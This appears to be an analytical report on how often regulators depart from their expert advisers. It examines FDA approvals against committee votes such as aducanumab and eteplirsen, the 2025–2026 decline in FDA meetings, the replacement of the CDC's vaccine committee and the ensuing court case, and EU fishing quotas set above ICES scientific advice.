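The FDA spent nine months considering aducanumab for ordinary approval. On 7 April 2021, an internal council of senior staff reacted unfavourably. By 26 April, officials were recommending accelerated approval to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre, on the grounds that the drug reduced amyloid plaque. She agreed, as did most of the senior officials present, but the head of the Office of Biostatistics said the evidence did not support any approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

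Neither the internal council nor the advisory committee had considered this basis for approval. At the November meeting, Dunn had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. In 2018 guidance that was still in force, the FDA had found no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict clinical benefit. The agency told the House committees that it had since drawn on data from three antibody programmes, including data that were not available when the advisers met.

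Across the dose groups in three aducanumab trials, larger reductions in plaque, the surrogate endpoint, generally went with slower decline. But this comparison has only one data point per group, and the high-dose group in Study 301 did not fit the pattern. Among individual patients, Massie found no compelling correlation between plaque and decline.

The change of route let the FDA approve the drug without formally contradicting the vote, because the members had answered a question about clinical benefit and the agency relied on a different standard. But according to the FDA's clinical reviewer, most members accepted that aducanumab affected plaque, the surrogate, and doubted that this effect was related to how patients fared.

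### The FDA's reply and the resignations

On the day of the approval, Dunn wrote to the committee's chairman. In the letter, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) acknowledged the 10 to 0 vote, attributed it largely to the conflict between the trials and explained why the FDA thought accelerated approval suited a drug whose benefit remained uncertain. The agency's medical review also included a section on the advisers' objections, titled "response and rebuttal". The trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* described this as an extensive effort to counter the panel's criticisms, and noted that the agency had taken the unusual step of citing data from two antibodies that were still experimental, lecanemab, which Biogen was developing with the Japanese company Eisai, and Eli Lilly's donanemab.

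Three committee members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine who co-wrote the Health Affairs study and several of the other studies discussed above. In his resignation letter (Kesselheim, 2021), he called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He objected that the FDA had excluded the key question about amyloid from the discussion, and that the wording of some voting questions seemed slanted towards approval. He also asked the FDA to justify its decision in detail whenever it overrules clear advice against a drug. His part in the controversy doesn't undermine the counts, which rest on public records, but it is relevant when weighing the remedies he proposes.

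### Outside checks after the approval

After the FDA approved Biogen's aducanumab, several large medical centres, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to add it to their lists of drugs. In April 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients taking part in approved or government-supported studies. This severely reduced the potential market, because Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the drug's target patients. The company initially priced the drug at $56,000 per patient per year and had hoped for peak sales of $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021.

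The European Medicines Agency recommended rejecting aducanumab, and Biogen withdrew its application before the agency had finished re-examining that recommendation, according to a report linked from Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility*.

The FDA's first label allowed treatment of Alzheimer's disease at any stage, although both large trials had enrolled only patients with early disease. A month later, after criticism from doctors, Biogen asked for a narrower label and the FDA agreed.

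The House inquiry came too late to affect the drug's commercial prospects. Its staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year before the application, many of which the agency had not properly recorded. They also found that after the FDA's statisticians raised concerns, the agency stopped inviting them to the joint working group. The FDA's internal review had defended the close contact as appropriate, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments. The inquiry recommended better records and a protocol for joint briefing documents, but it had no power over the approval.

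In February 2024, Biogen announced that it was taking aducanumab off the market, citing financial concerns. It planned to end trials that May and stop supplying existing patients in November, according to a later update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020). The FDA had given the company until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial that would have tested the drug's benefit directly, but the trial ended without establishing whether the drug helped patients.

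Later results from other antibodies partly support the FDA's reasoning about amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people, lecanemab slowed clinical decline, but gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials. Plaque removal may predict a benefit for some antibodies. These results do not show that aducanumab had one, however, and the advisers' objection to aducanumab's trials still stands.

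Medicare and hospitals were able to limit the use of aducanumab because it was expensive, it was given by infusion, and most patients had public insurance. If the FDA approved a cheap pill after a negative vote and patients paid for it themselves, it would probably meet much less resistance.

### Eteplirsen

The FDA had faced a similar dispute five years earlier over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease lose muscle strength because they cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, causes cells to skip part of the faulty gene and produce a shortened form of the protein.

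The main trial had 12 participants. All of them were taking the drug after the first 24 weeks, so Sarepta compared their progress with the records of untreated boys. In April 2016, the committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that this comparison did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. A majority also rejected the argument that the drug raised dystrophin enough to make a benefit likely. In a separate group of boys, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

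The FDA's own reviewers agreed with the committee, but Janet Woodcock, then director of the drug centre, decided to grant accelerated approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, appealed her decision within the agency. Robert Califf, the FDA Commissioner, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016. Kesselheim, who also sat on this committee, wrote that the leadership had considered the company's finances, which the advisers had not discussed.

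European regulators refused to authorise eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had required Sarepta to report a confirmatory trial by 2021, but the trial was still running in 2024. In late 2025, Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. This is discouraging but indirect evidence about eteplirsen, which acts on a different part of the gene, and it does not settle whether eteplirsen works.

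### What became of the ten drugs

The ten drugs in the Health Affairs study range from cancer treatments to a brain-scanning agent, and their later records are mixed:

| Drug and year of approval | Use | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roflumilast, 2011 | Severe chronic lung disease | Two large trials found small reductions in flare-ups that missed significance in the main analysis | Unresolved |
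| Florbetapir, 2012 | Scans for amyloid plaque | Autopsies supported its accuracy, and doctors use it to select patients for amyloid drugs | Confirmed |
| Omacetaxine, 2012 | Chronic myeloid leukaemia | The FDA granted full approval in 2014 after longer follow-up, without a randomised trial | Confirmed, on weaker evidence |
| Olaparib, 2014 | Ovarian cancer | Randomised trials confirmed a benefit in other patients, but the maker withdrew the original late-stage use in 2022 | Confirmed, but not for the original use |
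| Panobinostat, 2015 | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | The FDA withdrew approval in 2022 at the company's request, with the confirmatory trials not done | Withdrawn |
| Flibanserin, 2015 | Low sexual desire in women | A pooled analysis found about half an extra satisfying sexual event a month | Unresolved |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | The confirmatory trial ran years late | Unresolved |
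| Selinexor, 2019 | Multiple myeloma | In a 2020 randomised trial, adding it to standard treatment extended the time before the cancer progressed from 9.5 to 13.9 months | Confirmed |
| Oliceridine, 2020 | Short-term pain relief | Its safety advantage over older opioids remains unproven | Unresolved |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Alzheimer's disease | Biogen ended sales and the confirmatory trial in 2024 | Withdrawn |

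By this rough classification, later evidence supported four of the drugs, two left the market and four remain unresolved. A stricter reader might not count olaparib or omacetaxine among the supported drugs. Neither withdrawal shows that the drug was ineffective, because each company gave up before a trial had shown whether the drug worked.

The larger study by Daval and colleagues, covered in the previous section, found 20 approvals after a negative vote. It counted every application for a new drug, including new versions and combinations of old ingredients, such as a long-acting form of the painkiller hydrocodone, whereas the Health Affairs study counted only novel drugs. The larger study also followed approvals almost a year longer, to November 2022.

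Flibanserin accounts for another difference. Its committee voted against it in 2010 but in favour in 2015, shortly before approval. The Health Affairs study counts it as a negative vote, while the larger study uses the later vote. At most nine of the ten listed drugs can therefore be among the larger study's 20, so at least 11 of the 20 are not on the list. Citeline's figure of six approvals against advice from 2017 to 2022 comes from a third count, which includes medical devices.

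The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from approvals or from negative votes. In the Health Affairs study, 10 of the 114 approvals that had gone to a committee (9%) followed a negative vote. In the larger study, the FDA approved the drug after 20 of the 60 negative votes (33%).

### Whether the advisers or the agency proved right

The ten cases do not clearly support either side. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%. They are not a random sample, since the FDA chose which advice to override and presumably picked the drugs it thought most promising. The list also omits the drugs the agency rejected after a negative vote, some of which might have helped patients. A fair test would compare all drugs that received negative votes, including the rejected ones, with those that received positive votes.

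A drug's later success also doesn't necessarily prove that the advisers who voted against it were wrong. The FDA approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib without waiting for the trial results their committees wanted to see. Selinexor's trial succeeded the following year, but the advisers had only said that the FDA should wait for it. Early approval gave patients with few remaining options a useful drug about a year sooner, but it also exposed them to a toxic drug before anyone knew how much it helped. Brennan cites a critic's calculation that 8.9% of patients in the original trial had fatal adverse events attributed to the drug.

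In 2011, an FDA advisory committee voted 13 to 3 against approving florbetapir immediately, but unanimously supported approval if the company trained doctors to read the scans consistently. The FDA approved it the next year, after the company had developed a training programme. Calling the vote negative leaves out the committee's conditional support. The advisers and the agency were both right, and the advice improved the product.

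Aducanumab and eteplirsen are the approvals that most clearly support the advisers' judgment. For both drugs, the committee doubted that the trials showed a benefit, FDA reviewers were divided or opposed, and the doubt remains after years of sales. The FDA took a risk by approving them on condition that the companies produce better evidence, and neither company did so on time.

### Answering the advisers in writing

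The FDA seldom explains why it departs from its committees' advice, but it did so for aducanumab in a "response and rebuttal" section. Craven reports that the Health Affairs researchers consider this section a "prototype" for other cases and compare it to agencies' replies to public comments on proposed rules. A published reply would let outsiders check whether officials had understood the objections and had evidence to answer them.

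The FDA's reply on aducanumab is a seriously flawed model, though. The agency gave its answers when it announced the decision, so the advisers could not respond before it took effect. It also relied partly on data the advisers had not seen and approved the drug on a basis they had not discussed. The nuclear Safety Board's procedure, described earlier, avoids the timing problem by requiring an exchange of written positions before the final decision. The FDA could get a similar result by reconvening a committee whenever the grounds for approval change, as it did with flibanserin when new data arrived.

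There is still a good case for leaving the final decision with the agency. Califf, who returned as Commissioner in 2022, told an industry meeting in 2023 that the purpose of a committee was "not to produce gladiator votes", according to Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. He wanted advice from outside experts but thought that full-time civil servants should decide on approval. FDA staff also have months to study an application, far longer than a committee has. Binding votes would also have kept selinexor from patients until its trial results were available. Officials can learn more from members' reasons than from the tally, and the agency describes its own practice this way in Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*.

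None of these arguments justifies keeping the FDA's reasons private. If the discussion matters more than the vote, it makes sense for the agency to respond to it in writing, and officials would still be free to disagree. The main risk of requiring the FDA to respond to advice it rejects is that officials who expect a hostile vote could avoid the requirement by not holding a meeting.

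## Agencies that stop asking for advice or replace the advisers

An agreement rate leaves out cases in which officials avoided a vote by not holding a meeting. An official who does need a vote can replace the committee's members with people who have different views. Either way, the rate can stay at 85% or even rise while outside experts lose influence over decisions. The FDA has consulted its committees less and less often for over a decade, and in June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

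### The fall in FDA meetings

Committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2011 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to Craven's report on the *Health Affairs* study. The number of meetings held by the FDA's human drug committees fell less steeply, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. Their count also includes meetings about safety questions, new uses of old drugs and applications the agency refused.

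The agreement rate hardly changed over those years, but the FDA approved 94% of its new drugs in 2021 without advice from a committee. Suppose an agency decides on 40 drugs a year, consults its advisers on 24 and follows them on 21, an agreement rate of 88%. Ten years later it consults them on two drugs and follows them on both. Agreement has risen to 100%, but the share of decisions that outside experts review has fallen from 60% to 5%. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate should also publish the share of decisions that experts reviewed.

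Some of the fall may be harmless. The FDA has far more in-house expertise than it had in the 1960s, many new drugs raise no question that outsiders could help with, and the pandemic disrupted meetings in 2020 and 2021. But the agency gives only broad reasons for not referring a drug, and the *Health Affairs* researchers questioned whether it has stable criteria. They want it to publish criteria in advance so that the public can check each referral decision against them.

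### Proposals to end votes or meetings

Califf, who was FDA Commissioner until January 2025, suggested in several interviews that votes can be useful but need not happen at every meeting. Committee members disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of 30 current and former members interviewed in 2024 gave voting the highest score for importance on a five-point scale. In a larger survey by the firm 3D Communications, 95% of more than 400 current and former members wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products.

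Committee members have an interest in keeping their votes, and neither survey tested whether votes improve decisions. The better argument for voting is that outsiders can compare the result with what the agency does. After a discussion without a vote, officials can find support in the transcript for almost any decision. Califf's side also has a point, because a vote answers only the question the agency wrote, and two of the 2026 votes described below depended heavily on the wording.

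George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, went further in September 2025, saying he was considering whether to "abandon" meetings on specific drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work for the company and the agency. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, he then appeared to back away from the idea in an interview, and he resigned in November amid an inquiry into his personal conduct. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies nevertheless attributed the absence of new meetings largely to a decision that September to phase them out for individual drugs.

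The workload argument has some merit, since each meeting takes months of preparation. The claim that the committees are redundant is harder to accept, because the FDA went against their advice in 12% to 22% of the votes that researchers counted. That would never have happened if the committees only repeated what staff already thought.

In the summer of 2025 the FDA also tried a different format, the expert panel, convening one on a common class of antidepressants during pregnancy and another on menopause and hormone therapy. Medical experts and people who follow the agency criticised both as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that "they didn't want any real difference of opinion". The law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced to prevent this.

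### Nine months without a drug meeting

In July 2025, an FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 1 that the makers of the antipsychotic Rexulti had not shown it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA rejected the application in September. No committee considered another drug until 30 April 2026. The vaccine advisers met twice in between, but only to choose strains for upcoming vaccines.

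McKenzie, a senior editor at BioSpace, and a colleague collected explanations from industry consultants and executives. One pointed to staff shortages and unstable leadership, since five people had run the drug centre in 16 months. Another thought that faster internal reviews often produce an answer before anyone can organise a public meeting. A third, the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman, saw a turn towards "fiat decision-making". None of them had inside evidence, and the explanations could all be true.

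The FDA was also short of advisers. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members for a cancer committee session in May 2025, and described the result as "absolute chaos". Temporary members had made up half the voters in the meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then Commissioner, had limited the role of drug company employees on committees to reduce conflicts of interest. Industry representatives don't vote, so this affected only the discussion.

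Jefferies found that the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations in three of the seven committee reviews it counted in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

Seven cases are too few to establish a change. If the FDA's true rate of departure had stayed at 16%, three or more departures in seven would occur about 9% of the time. Jefferies's method is also unclear. BioSpace refers to seven meetings, but a single session in May covered four drugs, so the seven are probably applications. In June 2026, BioSpace reported, Jefferies put agreement at 84% for 2020 through 2025. Its earlier figures imply the same rate for 2020 to 2024 alone, and by its own counts of meetings, adding 2025 should have lowered the rate to about 81%.

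### What followed the votes of 2026

Five prominent votes in 2026 allow a comparison of what FDA reviewers thought beforehand, how the committee voted, and what the government then did.

| Product | FDA reviewers before the vote | Committee vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camizestrant, for breast cancer | Questioned the trial's design | 6–3 against | Accelerated approval in September |
| mFlusiva, a flu vaccine | Largely favourable | 9–0 for | Approval on 5 August |
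| Deramiocel, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Opposed | 9–3 against | Rejection on 20 November |
| RP1, for melanoma | Opposed | 10–3 for | Accelerated approval on 6 August |
| Seven peptides for pharmacy compounding | Opposed | Narrowly for six of them | Health department stopped enforcing against the six in October |

Outcomes matched the advice in four of the five rows (80%), which is close to the historical rate. The table lists only the year's best-known cases, so that percentage means little by itself, and the individual histories are more informative.

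The FDA's approval of Moderna's flu vaccine matched its advisers' vote, but this agreement is little evidence of their influence, because the agency's important change of mind came four months before they voted. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's application, objecting to the vaccine that the trial had used for comparison, and then reversed itself within about two weeks. By the time the committee met in June, Vinay Prasad, the head of the biologics centre who had been closely involved in the refusal, had left the agency, and staff had written that the application met all its planned criteria for success. The advisers endorsed the vaccine unanimously, and the FDA then approved it (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*).

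The FDA's approval of camizestrant was the clearest departure from its advisers' view. AstraZeneca's trial switched patients to the drug when a blood test found a particular mutation, before scans showed that the cancer had grown. Switching cut the risk of progression or death by 56%, but committee members repeatedly raised the lack of a proven survival benefit, which the trial was too small to detect. They voted 6 to 3 that it had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit. AstraZeneca's *US FDA decision date on camizestrant extended* (2026) reports that the FDA then asked for further analyses and postponed its decision. The agency granted accelerated approval in September, as it had for aducanumab after a negative vote. The extra data make the approval easier to defend, but the committee never discussed them in public. *AstraZeneca’s Oncology Engine Faces a Key Test After Camizestrant Miss*,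 published by the investment site Insider Monkey, reports that the drug later missed the main goal of a separate trial, though that result doesn't settle whether the early switch helps patients.

The FDA's review of deramiocel, a cell therapy made by Capricor Therapeutics, shows how an agency can skip a meeting and how much the wording of a question matters. During the first review, in 2025, an FDA office director scheduled a committee meeting, and Prasad reportedly cancelled it on his own authority, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. The FDA rejected the therapy that July. Capricor returned with a larger trial that mainly measured arm function, and this time the agency held a meeting. The FDA asked the advisers only about heart disease, which was a secondary measure in the trial but the use for which Capricor had originally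 sought approval.

FDA staff and Capricor also disagreed about which statistical plan governed the trial. The staff used the plan in force when the study began and said Capricor had finalised its later version after learning who had received the drug. Capricor called the early plan an unsigned draft and said it had finalised the later one before learning this. BioSpace reported that one member who voted no told the meeting her answer depended on the question as asked. Capricor then asked the FDA to consider arm function instead, and the agency took three more months to do so.

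The FDA based its November rejection on more than the advisers' doubts. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency, in an unusual public statement, accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". Capricor's chief executive replied that an outside audit commissioned by the company found no manipulation. A researcher would record the case as agreement between the FDA and the committee, even though the committee had not voted on one of the FDA's reasons.

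RP1, an engineered virus from the company Replimune, comes closest to a case where advice changed a decision. The FDA had rejected it twice. Its reviewers argued that the trial, which had no comparison group, could not separate the effect of RP1 from that of the approved drug given with it, and they told the committee that the data were "not interpretable". The committee voted on whether the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" (Replimune 2026), not on approval. Ten of the thirteen members answered yes, some with evident reluctance. The FDA approved RP1 a week later.

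The agency's target date fell three days after the meeting, and BioSpace asked whether it was all for show. A former FDA biologist publicly predicted a third rejection. He was wrong, which is some evidence that the vote mattered. But Makary and Prasad had left in the spring, and their temporary successors had already begun to reverse decisions on drugs for rare diseases. Twenty-two scientists had petitioned for RP1 the year before, so the new leaders could also foresee how a panel of melanoma specialists would vote. Perhaps they already wanted to approve the drug and needed the vote only as support against their own reviewers.

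The same doubt is stronger for peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing and weight loss. Pharmacies may compound, or mix to order, only certain ingredients, and in 2023 the FDA barred several of these peptides over safety concerns. In July 2026 the committee on compounding narrowly backed adding six of seven to the permitted list "despite a lack of substantive evidence", according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). The FDA's career scientists had opposed the change. By law, the agency must consult this committee before it proposes an addition, but it can reject the advice.

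The FDA has not yet added the six peptides to the list, which requires a formal rule. In October, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had embraced peptides, announced that his department would not act against pharmacies and doctors who compound them if they meet certain conditions. Steinzor (2026) points out in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* that the policy came from Kennedy's office, not the FDA. In its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), HHS justifies the policy by public interest in the peptides and the lack of approved alternatives, and cites the committee's meetings in support. Kennedy followed advice that suited him and that the FDA's own scientists had argued against.

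### How the vaccine committee advises the CDC

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Typically the FDA approves a vaccine, the committee reviews the data and votes, and the CDC decides whether to recommend it. The committee's votes are formally as non-binding as an FDA panel's, but other laws attach consequences to them. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends without charging the patient, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, and in some states pharmacists can't give a vaccine without the committee's recommendation.

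Before 2025 the CDC adopted its vaccine advisory committee's votes almost routinely. The best-known exception came in September 2021, when CDC director Rochelle Walensky recommended COVID-19 boosters for people at high risk of infection at work, although the committee had voted 9 to 6 against including them. This description is based on the committee's general reputation, not a vote-by-vote count, so there is no percentage to compare with the 78% to 88% found for the FDA.

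### The dismissals of June 2025

In May 2025, without a committee vote, Kennedy withdrew the recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women get COVID-19 vaccines. The next month he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, citing their financial ties to the drug industry, and appointed new ones. The new committee voted that year to recommend only flu vaccines free of the preservative thimerosal, to advise against a combined measles and chickenpox shot for children under four, and to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision. In December it ended the long-standing advice that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors if the mother tests negative for the virus.

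The government adopted all four changes. The agreement rate for those votes would be 100%, higher than any measured at the FDA, but it would not show that the government had replaced the entire committee. The replacement is visible in the content of the advice. Within months of it, the committee reversed a position on hepatitis B that its predecessors had held for decades. New evidence can also justify a reversal, so it matters whether the committee cited any, and critics say it did not.

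In January 2026 the CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine recommendations by about a third. This time it did not consult ACIP, even though Kennedy had chosen the committee's members.

In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the lawyer Siri defends the dismissals, arguing that the old members were devoted to promoting vaccines and paid little attention to safety. In his view the new committee brought some balance, because some members supported vaccines as readily as the old ones and others also weighed safety. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate worry, since an adviser with industry money may well lean towards approval. But dismissing all 17 members at once is a blunt remedy, because it also removes people without such ties and leaves one official to choose every successor.

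### The court rulings

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 federal district judge Brian Murphy issued a preliminary order suspending the new childhood schedule because the CDC had not consulted ACIP, which he held the law required. He also suspended the members' appointments, because the committee lacked fair balance and some members lacked the necessary expertise, and the committee's votes, because the appointments were in doubt.

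The CDC was free to reject the committee's advice, but under the first part of Murphy's reasoning it could not skip asking for it. The second part adds that officials must ask people who are qualified to answer. For drugs, by contrast, the FDA Commissioner may decide whether to hold a committee hearing, so a court has much less to enforce in response to the fall in drug meetings.

The government appealed only the part about the appointments, according to Siri, so a win would still leave the other two parts in force. Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports that in June the medical groups accused the health department of stalling its own appeal for months. At the October hearing, the appeal judges raised doubts about Murphy's order, and one said he couldn't tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting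 RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

Kennedy could have appointed a properly qualified committee in the meantime. Experts who oppose his policies make this point in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises *Guardian* reporting, and so does Siri, who supports him. The department's lawyer told the appeal court that any new committee would end up "right back in court". That explains some caution, but a committee chosen by the ordinary procedure would be much easier to defend. tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, a newsletter from Children's Health Defense, reports that the CDC asked for nominations in October. Kennedy once chaired Children's Health Defense, a vaccine-critical group that has tried to join the case. The appeal was still pending in October, and ACIP had not met since December 2025.

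The FDA approved Moderna's flu vaccine in August after a unanimous vote of its advisers, but ACIP has not considered it, so insurers do not have to cover it. Patients are already paying for it, including a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 after his doctor recommended it. If ACIP recommends the vaccine in December 2026, plans that run by calendar year would have to cover it from January 2028. A recommendation one month later would delay that to January 2029.

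## European fishing quotas and scientific advice

An international body sends fisheries ministers in the European Union (EU) a recommended maximum catch for each major fish stock every year, so they can't easily escape unwelcome advice by cancelling a meeting or replacing the advisers, as US health officials could. They can set a higher quota, though, and they have a reason to, since it brings their own fishing fleets more income that year. Both the advice and the quota are in tonnes, so researchers can measure how far ministers depart from the advice as well as how often.

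### From stock assessment to quota

The advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific organisation that also advises Norway, Iceland, the UK and others. Its scientists use catch records, surveys and tagging data to estimate the spawning stock (the total weight of fish able to breed) and the rate at which boats are removing fish. They then project how the stock would change under different catch levels.

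ICES aims for maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. If the spawning stock falls below a trigger level, ICES advises a lower fishing rate than the one that would normally produce this yield. Below a second, lower limit, the stock may produce too few young fish, and ICES then aims to bring it back above that limit.

According to *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016), the European Commission next consults regional councils of industry and environmental groups, negotiates with non-EU countries over shared stocks, and proposes a total allowable catch (TAC) for each stock. National ministers then set the final, legally binding figures in about three days of closed talks each year.

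Each country receives a fixed percentage of the total allowable catch (TAC), based on its past catches. Ministers who want 10% more fish for their country's boats must therefore usually persuade the other ministers to raise the whole TAC by 10%. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments over TACs were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

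### How often and how far quotas exceed the advice

O'Leary, Smart and colleagues (2011), in *Fisheries mismanagement*, compared quotas with scientific advice for 11 stocks from 1987 to 2011. Ministers set the total allowable catch (TAC) above the recommended level in 68% of decisions, and TACs averaged 33% above the advice. The most extreme case was the 1993 TAC for hake off Spain and Portugal, which was 1,100% above the advice, according to *Politics is driving fish stocks to collapse*. O'Leary said that, according to the team's model, such behaviour "virtually guarantees the collapse of fish stocks". That now looks too bleak, because Carpenter and colleagues cite several studies that found the first signs of recovery in EU waters.

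Carpenter's team covered many more stocks. They collected about 3,000 TAC decisions on 47 species from 2001 to 2015 and could compare about half of them with ICES advice. They treated the advice as a limit, so a quota at or below it counted as zero excess. They added up all the tonnes above the limit and divided by the total tonnes advised. This method gives large stocks more weight and still works when ICES advises no catch. Some earlier studies had arbitrarily recorded the quota in such cases as 100% too high.

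On this measure, ministers exceeded the advice by an average of 20%, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers exceeded the advice for about seven in ten quotas throughout. A plain agreement rate would have stayed near 30%, compared with 78% to 88% for the FDA and its committees. It would have missed most of the improvement because it counts a quota 1% above the advice the same as one that is double the advice.

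The seven-in-ten figure is also less certain than the fall in tonnage. ICES and the EU often draw the boundaries of fishing areas differently, and when the researchers asked the Commission how it matches the two, it did not explain. The researchers had to assume that the advice divides equally between overlapping areas, which could make a quota appear slightly above the advice when ministers had meant to follow it.

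Two campaigning organisations have made later counts:

| Study | Quotas covered | Share above advice | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Leary and colleagues | 11 stocks, 1987–2011 | 68% | 33% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | All comparable EU quotas, 2001–2015 | 69% | 20% |
| Pew (2016) | 90 quotas in north-western waters, 2016 | 48% | 88%, among quotas above advice only |
| New Economics Foundation (2017) | Atlantic quotas, 2017 | 76 quotas | 6% |

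Pew's figure of 88% for 2016 is much higher than the New Economics Foundation's 13%. Pew averaged only the quotas that exceeded the advice, and probably gave small stocks as much weight as large ones. The Foundation, a British think tank where Carpenter worked, found that the excess for 2017 was more than 217,000 tonnes. It published its last annual count in 2020. That year, *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, 2020) still described ministers as consistently setting limits above the advice.

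### Which countries gained

Denmark gained the most fish from quotas set above scientific advice, about 90,000 tonnes a year, followed by the UK with 77,000. Relative to the catch ICES advised, Spain and Portugal gained most, at 37% each, and Finland least, at 10%. Carpenter and colleagues think the countries that benefited most probably lobbied hardest for higher quotas, but the talks are closed, so there is no public record to test this.

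Spain and Portugal also faced the deepest advised cuts, averaging 23% and 24% a year. Across the 15 countries, deeper advised cuts generally went with larger excesses, and each statistically explained about 56% of the variation in the other. Ministers may resist advice more when it costs their fleets more. The link could also run the other way, because fishing above the advice one year depletes the stock and leads ICES to advise another cut the next. An older study the team cites, covering 1984 to 1992, found good compliance only when the proposed changes were small.

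### The legal target of 2013

The EU's 2013 reform of its Common Fisheries Policy required countries to fish all stocks at rates consistent with maximum sustainable yield by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest. This gave ICES's advice legal support, since ICES uses the same objective, but ministers still set each quota and the law did not bind non-EU countries.

Adherence was better after the reform than in 2001, but most of the improvement came before the reform. O'Leary's team found no evidence that a previous reform, in 2002, improved decisions, though in Carpenter's larger sample the excess fell over the following years. After 2013, the figures moved in both directions. The excess was 7% in 2015 and, in a separate series, 13% in 2016 and 6% in 2017. In north-western waters, Pew found that the share of quotas above the advice fell from 59% to 48% between 2015 and 2016, while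 the average excess among those quotas rose from 72% to 88%. The Commission counted 36 stocks with quotas in line with the target in both years, according to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016).

None of these counts can isolate the effect of the law, because all EU quotas came under it at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Recovering stocks could also have narrowed the gap by making the advice easier to accept. The deadline may still have helped by giving the Commission and campaigners a date to hold ministers to.

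Ministers still departed from scientific advice on some stocks when they set Baltic Sea quotas for 2027, seven years after the final deadline. They raised the limit for sprat by 44%, in line with the advice, and the limit for central Baltic herring by 71%, which the Council of the EU said was below the recommended level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*. But they refused the Commission's proposed cuts of 88% and 51% to by-catch limits for the two Baltic cod stocks, and of 45% for western herring (24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*). By-catch limits cover only fish that boats catch by accident. The Council itself described both cod stocks as in poor condition.

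### Mackerel

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russia fishes the stock in international waters. The six coastal states have had no common agreement on how to share the catch since 2010, so countries have set their own quotas, and their total has exceeded the scientific advice every year. Catches have been 39% above the advice on average, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

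The governments often agree on a total and then claim shares that add up to more than 100% of it. For 2025, the six coastal states accepted the 576,958 tonnes that ICES had advised, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. The quotas that countries declared, including some carried over from the previous year, came to 760,714 tonnes.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Agreed total (tonnes) | Sum of countries' own quotas (tonnes) |
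|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | 576,958, by six parties | 760,714 |
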